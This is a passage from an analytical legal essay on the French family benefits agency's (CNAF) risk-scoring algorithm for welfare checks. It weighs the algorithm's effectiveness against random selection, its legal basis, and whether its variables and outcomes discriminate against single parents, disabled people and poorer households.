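The 43% estimate is derived from the 55% average, which includes the model's own checks, and assumes that the model accounted for the same share of on-site checks in 2019 as in 2021. The model's on-site checks therefore seem to find overpayments more often than those chosen by other methods, but the overpayments are smaller. Its documentary checks are right less often than the income checks, but bring in more than four times as much per check as all other documentary checks combined. Which method looks better depends on whether one compares success rates or the amount of money per check.

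A deeper problem with using the income checks as a yardstick is that each one starts from a contradiction in the household's own records, such as two conflicting statements of income, so inspectors often find a mistake. They can only do as many of these checks as there are contradictions, and the model is meant to find overpayments that have left no such trace. Some of the other on-site checks presumably have the same advantage, because something in the file prompted them. The comparison is a good reason to follow up contradictions first, but it does not show how to choose the next file when they run out.

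The CNAF reports that its 166,000 model-led checks in 2024 made up less than 1% of all checks and accounted for 26% of the fraud detected. The total must therefore exceed 16.6 million, roughly four times the number of on-site and documentary checks in 2021. The CNAF must be counting something else as well, probably automated comparisons of records. This weakens the comparison, because a home visit will naturally uncover more fraud than an automated comparison would.

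Fraud is also a doubtful measure of success for a model that predicts overpayments. The applicants insist that the court weigh the intrusion only against the aim of recovering overpayments, because fighting fraud has constitutional standing in France and recovering overpayments does not.

Random selection is a fairer baseline. It requires no profiling, and the applicants propose it in their December reply, alongside criteria that staff would draw up from known patterns of serious fraud. The CNAF's working group expected a debate about random checks to be hard to avoid. In the CNAF's random sample, 18% of files contained an overpayment of the kind the model predicts, so inspectors choosing 166,000 files at random could expect to find about 30,000 such cases.

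The published figures do not fully show whether the model does better than random selection. Its rates of 60.2% for on-site checks and 26% for documentary checks count every overpayment, however small or brief, while the 18% for random files counts only large and lasting ones. The gap for on-site checks is so wide that the model very probably has a real advantage there, but its advantage in documentary checks is much less clear. If 18% of random files contain a large and lasting overpayment, the share containing any overpayment must be higher, and it may not be far below 26%. But documentary checks are less thorough than on-site ones and may miss mistakes that the inspections behind the random sample would catch. The CNAF could resolve this by publishing how many model-led checks of each type find an overpayment that meets its own definition of large and lasting.

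If the model clearly outperformed random selection, random selection would not be "just as effective", and the applicants would lose the narrow argument about necessity. Random selection would also subject most of the households it picked to a needless check, since at an 18% hit rate inspectors must open between five and six files for each one they are looking for. The court would still have to decide whether the gain justifies the intrusion, and the applicants have a stronger case there. Efficiency alone can't settle that question, because the CNAF processes data about 32 million people, 13.5 million of them children, to choose a little over 1% of households.

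The advantage may also shrink, because the CNAF plans to check files further down the list. The top 1% is 138,000 files, and the top 5% is 690,000. The further down inspectors go, the closer their results should come to those of random selection.

The applicants also object to how detailed the data is. To calculate how many months a couple worked in the past year, the model needs 24 entries, one per person per month. Older versions used the number of days on which recipients had logged on to the website and the number of emails in their files. The CNAF maintains that its variables relate directly to the model's purpose. This is hard to accept for the number of emails, which may correlate with overpayments without anyone knowing why.

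The 2026 model uses far fewer variables, so this objection is weaker against it. But if the shorter list works about as well, the CNAF was using more data than it needed, which may strengthen the objection to its past scoring.

The applicants' most far-reaching claim is that the scoring destroys the essence of the rights to privacy and data protection. If the court agreed, it would not have to weigh the scoring's benefits. The claim seems hard to sustain, because the CNAF already holds much of the data to calculate welfare payments.

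### Does any law authorise the scoring?

In case these arguments and the discrimination claims fail, the applicants also argue that the scoring has no legal basis. In 2022 the CNAF described the scoring as necessary to meet a legal obligation, citing articles of the Social Security Code and a 2013 decree on internal controls. The applicants answer that these texts make the CNAF responsible for checking that it pays benefits correctly, but do not mention scoring recipients. France's data protection authority authorised a version of the scoring in 2010, but the applicants say that authorisation covered a different purpose, detecting fraud, and lost all effect when the GDPR came into force.

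The GDPR requires less than this argument suggests. Under it, the law must set the purpose of the processing and "may" contain specific provisions on the types of data and the procedures. A general duty to check payments could be enough for ordinary processing. The European Convention on Human Rights gives the argument more support, because it requires that people be able to foresee how the state may interfere with their private lives. A recipient reading the Social Security Code would be unlikely to guess that the CAF gives every household a monthly score.

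If the score counts as an automated decision under Article 22, a general duty to check payments is not enough, because the article requires a law that authorises such decisions and protects the people they affect.

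## France: does the score discriminate?

Even if French law authorises the scoring, the CNAF must not discriminate in how it scores. The applicants mainly claim that the scoring discriminates indirectly, because the checks fall disproportionately on groups the law protects. In case the Conseil d'État rejects that claim, they also argue that some of the model's variables discriminate directly.

### What the law prohibits

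A French law of 27 May 2008 defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic on the law's list. The CNAF counts 26 grounds, including sex, family situation, age, disability and place of residence. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule or practice that looks neutral but puts people at a particular disadvantage on one of these grounds. A court can find indirect discrimination without proof of intent, but the rule or practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary and appropriate means. The law's definition offers this justification only for indirect discrimination, but the CNAF relies on it for both.

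In 2016 the French parliament made "particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation" a prohibited ground of discrimination. Sweden's Discrimination Act has no such ground. The parties disagree about whom the French ground covers. The CNAF argues that being a student, being economically inactive or receiving housing benefit is not a protected characteristic. The applicants, led by La Quadrature du Net, replied in December 2025 that anyone who receives a social benefit is economically vulnerable.

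Treating every benefit recipient as vulnerable seems too broad, since almost all larger families receive family allowances. If every recipient were vulnerable, vulnerability as a ground of discrimination also couldn't distinguish the households the model targets from other recipients. The applicants have a better case for recipients of the minimum income (RSA), who receive it because they are poor.

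### The variables under attack

According to La Quadrature du Net's complaint, these characteristics raised a household's score in the 2014 model:

| Characteristic in the 2014 model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Disability allowance (AAH), with income declared quarterly | 1.90 |
| Widowed, divorced or separated in the past 18 months | 1.85 |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.55 |
| Partner over 60 | 1.37 |
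| Recipient under 34 | 1.13 |

Recipients of the disability allowance who have a job declare their income quarterly, so the first variable identifies disabled people in work. This is the applicants' clearest example of direct discrimination. The CNAF's best answer would be that these workers' situation is not comparable to that of others, because the allowance has its own declaration rules and so its own sources of error.

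La Quadrature du Net also ran five invented households through the 2014 code, acknowledging that it had to make assumptions about them, and got scores from 0.08 to 0.57. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde calculated an average score of 0.66 for a low-income parent who had divorced in the past 18 months. They estimated that checks began at about 0.60, though the threshold varies between local funds. The simulations show how the formula treats a given profile, but not how many real households fit it, and they don't cover the 2018 model.

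The 2026 model has no variable for disability, recent separation or the recipient's age. In their January 2026 brief, the applicants led by La Quadrature du Net therefore challenge other variables, such as receiving the RSA, having a partner without work or having a child over 19. The CNAF replies that it needs this information to calculate benefits. The applicants answer that choosing someone for a check disadvantages that person, whereas calculating a benefit disadvantages nobody. They are right about that, but they still have to show that the people they compare are in comparable situations, because a household that receives no *prime d'activité*, for example, cannot be overpaid that benefit.

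Their new claim that a variable on child maintenance penalises separated parents looks mistaken. In the annex to Caf's technical note, the odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declare receiving maintenance and for those that declare receiving none, which make up half the sample. The variable therefore seems to identify households that file quarterly income declarations, whether or not the parents have separated.

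Another variable, which has had too little scrutiny, sorts households by whether the recipient and any partner work. Two-earner couples have an odds ratio of 0.8, and couples in which the recipient's partner has no job have a ratio of 1.3. Nearly all single parents (98%) fall into a mixed category with a ratio of 1. The working group of the CNAF's ethics committee saw no direct discrimination here and noted that a ratio of 1 means no added risk. But the ratio is 1 only because the CNAF chose that category as its baseline. A working single parent has 1.25 times the odds of an otherwise identical two-earner couple (1 ÷ 0.8), and can move into the couple's category only by finding a partner. The working group did advise the CNAF to explain or redraw the categories.

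### Single parenthood as a stand-in for sex

The applicants argue that the 2014 model discriminated directly against women, even though it had no variable for single mothers. About 95% of single-parent recipients are women, compared with 80% of single parents in the general population. The CJEU treats a criterion as directly discriminatory if it is inseparable from a protected ground, and the applicants say that single parenthood meets this test.

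There are two problems with this. First, the 2014 variable recorded separation, and many people who separate have no children at home. Second, an overlap of 95% is very large but still leaves some single fathers. In the CJEU's cases on part-time work, 87% or 88% of those affected were women, and the complaint itself cites these cases under indirect discrimination.

The CNAF's figures for the 2018 model also suggest that sex is not what raises the score. Single mothers were 14% of recipient households and 40% of those with the highest scores. For single fathers, the figures were 1% and 4%. Both groups are heavily over-represented, but women bear nearly all of the burden because nearly all of the single parents are women. That fits the definition of indirect discrimination, unless the CNAF can justify the disparity.

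### Who was checked before and after the algorithm

The complaint's first evidence of indirect discrimination is *Politique de contrôle et lutte contre la fraude dans la branche Famille* (2016), a study by Vincent Dubois, Morgane Paris and Pierre-Edouard Weill. They used data from the CNAF, which cooperated with them but has since taken the study off its website. The figures are gaps in percentage points, apparently between a group's share of the people checked and its share of all recipients. A negative figure means that the CAFs checked disproportionately few people in the group.

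| Group and type of check | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents, on site | 16.4 | 18.1 | 29.2 |
| Economically inactive, on site | 18.6 | 18.7 | 26.1 |
| Lowest incomes, on site | 25.1 | 21.6 | 33.6 |
| Lowest incomes, documentary | 5.5 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Recipients under 30, documentary | −3.5 | 9.9 | 12 |
| Students, documentary | −6 | 13.3 | 13.9 |

The gap in on-site checks for single parents hardly changed between 2006 and 2010, then grew by 11 points over the next four years. This timing fits the applicants' argument, since the first model dates from 2010. But the gap was already large before the algorithm, so inspectors or the older selection rules had also been concentrating on single parents.

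The documentary checks are harder to interpret. For students and people under 30, nearly all of the change had happened by 2010, when the model had been in use for a year at most. Dubois and his colleagues attribute much of the overall shift to data mining, but say that checks on the consistency of declared income also contributed. The RSA replaced an older minimum income in the same period. Comparing years can't separate these causes, so the study shows that checks shifted towards poorer households, but not how much of the shift was due to the algorithm.

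In *Contrôler les assistés* (2021), Dubois reported that home checks in 2014 found an overpayment in 33.1% of cases for single mothers, 34.7% for economically inactive people, 45.6% for couples with children and 50.4% for people in work. If the CAFs had been choosing households purely by risk, checks on the most-checked groups would probably not have succeeded least often. However, the figures cover all home checks, including those the model did not prompt. Some checks on couples may have started from a visible contradiction in the file, which would raise their success rate.

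### The CNAF's case

The CNAF argues that benefits for poorer households produce more errors, and that any accurate method of finding errors will therefore lead to more checks on those households. Its main examples are the RSA and the *prime d'activité*, which require quarterly income declarations. Dubois, whom the applicants cite, describes the same mechanism and says that it can operate even if poorer households are as honest as others.

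The random control sample supports the CNAF on this. Among households receiving more than 250 euros a month in *prime d'activité*, 42% had an overpayment of the kind the model predicts, compared with 11% of those receiving none. Because the CNAF chose these files at random, the difference cannot be explained by heavier checking of poor households in the past.

The CNAF also changed how it chooses variables. It now keeps a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules can explain its link with overpayments. It dropped sex and address because no such explanation exists. It dropped nationality because the subject is so sensitive, even though some rules differ for foreigners. Disability benefits met the condition, but the statistical selection then eliminated them. The CNAF also left out past checks, so a household's score can't rise merely because inspectors have visited before. It left out past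 disputes and online behaviour such as logging on to its website, though it does use recipients' corrections to their pre-filled income declarations.

The CNAF adds that the model does not simply select the poorest households for checks. Households with no income have less to declare and so less to get wrong, and the CNAF says that random selection would lead to more checks on them than the model does. This is plausible, because in the random sample 15% of households with no income had a large and lasting overpayment, against 18% of all households and 26% of those with a small income. But the CNAF has not published the share of no-income households among its highest scores, which is needed to confirm the claim.

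### How much of the disparity risk explains

In October 2025 the CNAF's statistics department gave the ethics committee a study of which households the models target. The applicants obtained it and filed it with their December reply. For the 2018 model, it compares each group's share of all recipients, of the top 5% of scores and of the checks that the model prompted in 2024:

| Households | All recipients | Top 5% of scores | Model-led checks |
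|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Receiving the RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| One adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both foreign nationals | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Receiving the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

Based on these shares, a single-parent household was about five times as likely as other households to face a model-led check. The CNAF told the court in January 2026 that the study was not reliable or significant. The objection is weak for the 2018 model, because the study covers all recipients in 2024 and counts checks that took place. It is stronger for the 2026 model, for which the study could only calculate theoretical scores.

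Single parents do have more overpayments. According to the working group's minutes, 31% of them have a large and lasting one, compared with 18% of all recipients. They therefore account for 27% of all such overpayments, so if inspectors could check only households with one, about 27% of checks would fall on single parents. Under random selection the share would be 16%. The actual share in 2024 was 49%.

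The CNAF's argument about risk explains the rise from 16% to 27%, but not the rest. One possible explanation is that the model can only estimate probabilities, and inspectors start with the households it scores highest. If single parents are especially common among those households, they will dominate the checks, even though most overpayments are in households further down the list. This would not harm the CNAF's case, because the scores could still be accurate for everyone.

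The other possibility is that the model overestimates the risk for single parents. To test this, the CNAF would have to check whether inspectors find large and lasting overpayments equally often among single parents and other households with similar scores. It has not published this comparison. Its monitoring plan for the 2026 model lists overall success rates and each group's share of the checks, but not success rates by group. Dubois's 2014 figures are the nearest substitute, and they are unfavourable to the CNAF. Home checks on single mothers found an overpayment of any kind in 33.1% of cases, hardly more than the 31% of single parents in later random samples who had a large and lasting one. The years and definitions differ, so this doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, but it is a reason to publish the comparison.

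### Why leaving out a variable changes so little

The 2026 model has no variable for single parenthood. Yet single parents make up 43% of its top 5% of scores for the months before the income reform and 40% for the months after it. The 43% is the same share as in the 2018 model. The applicants report that foreign nationals also remain over-represented, although the model does not use nationality.

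If the CNAF deletes a variable for single parenthood and recalculates the formula, the scores change little, because other variables carry much of the same information. Single parents more often receive the RSA, or several benefits at once, and these characteristics raise the score. When the formula is recalculated, the odds ratios of these related variables change to capture part of what the deleted variable predicted. Leaving out a characteristic therefore helps against a claim of direct discrimination, but not against a claim about effects. To reduce the disparity itself, the CNAF would have to give up variables that predict overpayments, or adjust scores or selection by group, which would mean using the protected characteristic openly.

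### Can the CNAF justify the disparity?

The Defender of Rights, an independent authority that deals with discrimination, submitted observations to the court on 3 October 2025. According to the December reply, which quotes them, the Defender considered the applicants' evidence sufficient to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the CNAF then had to rebut. The Defender thought the CNAF had failed to do so because it had not shown that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to achieve its aims.

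The Defender's view supports the applicants, but they overstate it. In a press release for the coalition, La Quadrature du Net (2026) wrote that the Defender had confirmed serious discrimination, and the applicants told the court that the Defender saw no legitimate aim. But in the passage they quote, the Defender calls careful management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate objectives, and faults the CNAF for a lack of proof. The Defender also wrote before the CNAF published the 2026 model. La Quadrature du Net also says the internal study recognises "discriminatory effects", but the figures the applicants cite from it show over-representation, which is discrimination in law only if the CNAF fails to justify it.

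The applicants reply that the state wrote the complicated rules the CNAF cites and can't use them as a legitimate aim. But the CNAF's aim is to correct overpayments, and it cites complexity only to explain where they occur. The applicants' point is stronger as an argument about necessity, because the state could prevent many errors by simplifying declarations instead of checking more people. The income reform simplifies them, though by the CNAF's calculation it lowers single parents' share of the highest scores by only three percentage points.

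Necessity also depends on the alternatives. In March 2025, the CNAF set up an advisory ethics committee that included members from two of the organisations suing the CNAF. Its *Séance d'installation du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) reports that participants at the first meeting proposed judging each tool against realistic alternatives. Eight months later, the working group's minutes described random selection as the "only alternative" to using variables that reflect a household's economic situation.

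That ignores many intermediate options. The CNAF could, for instance, choose some files at random from a wider range of scores, which would spread checks over more kinds of household but find fewer overpayments. It plans instead to check more files, which the working group expects to reduce the disparity. On the group's figures, single parents would be about half of the households checked if inspectors covered the top 1% of scores, and 40% to 43% if they covered the top 5%. But the number of single-parent households checked would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.
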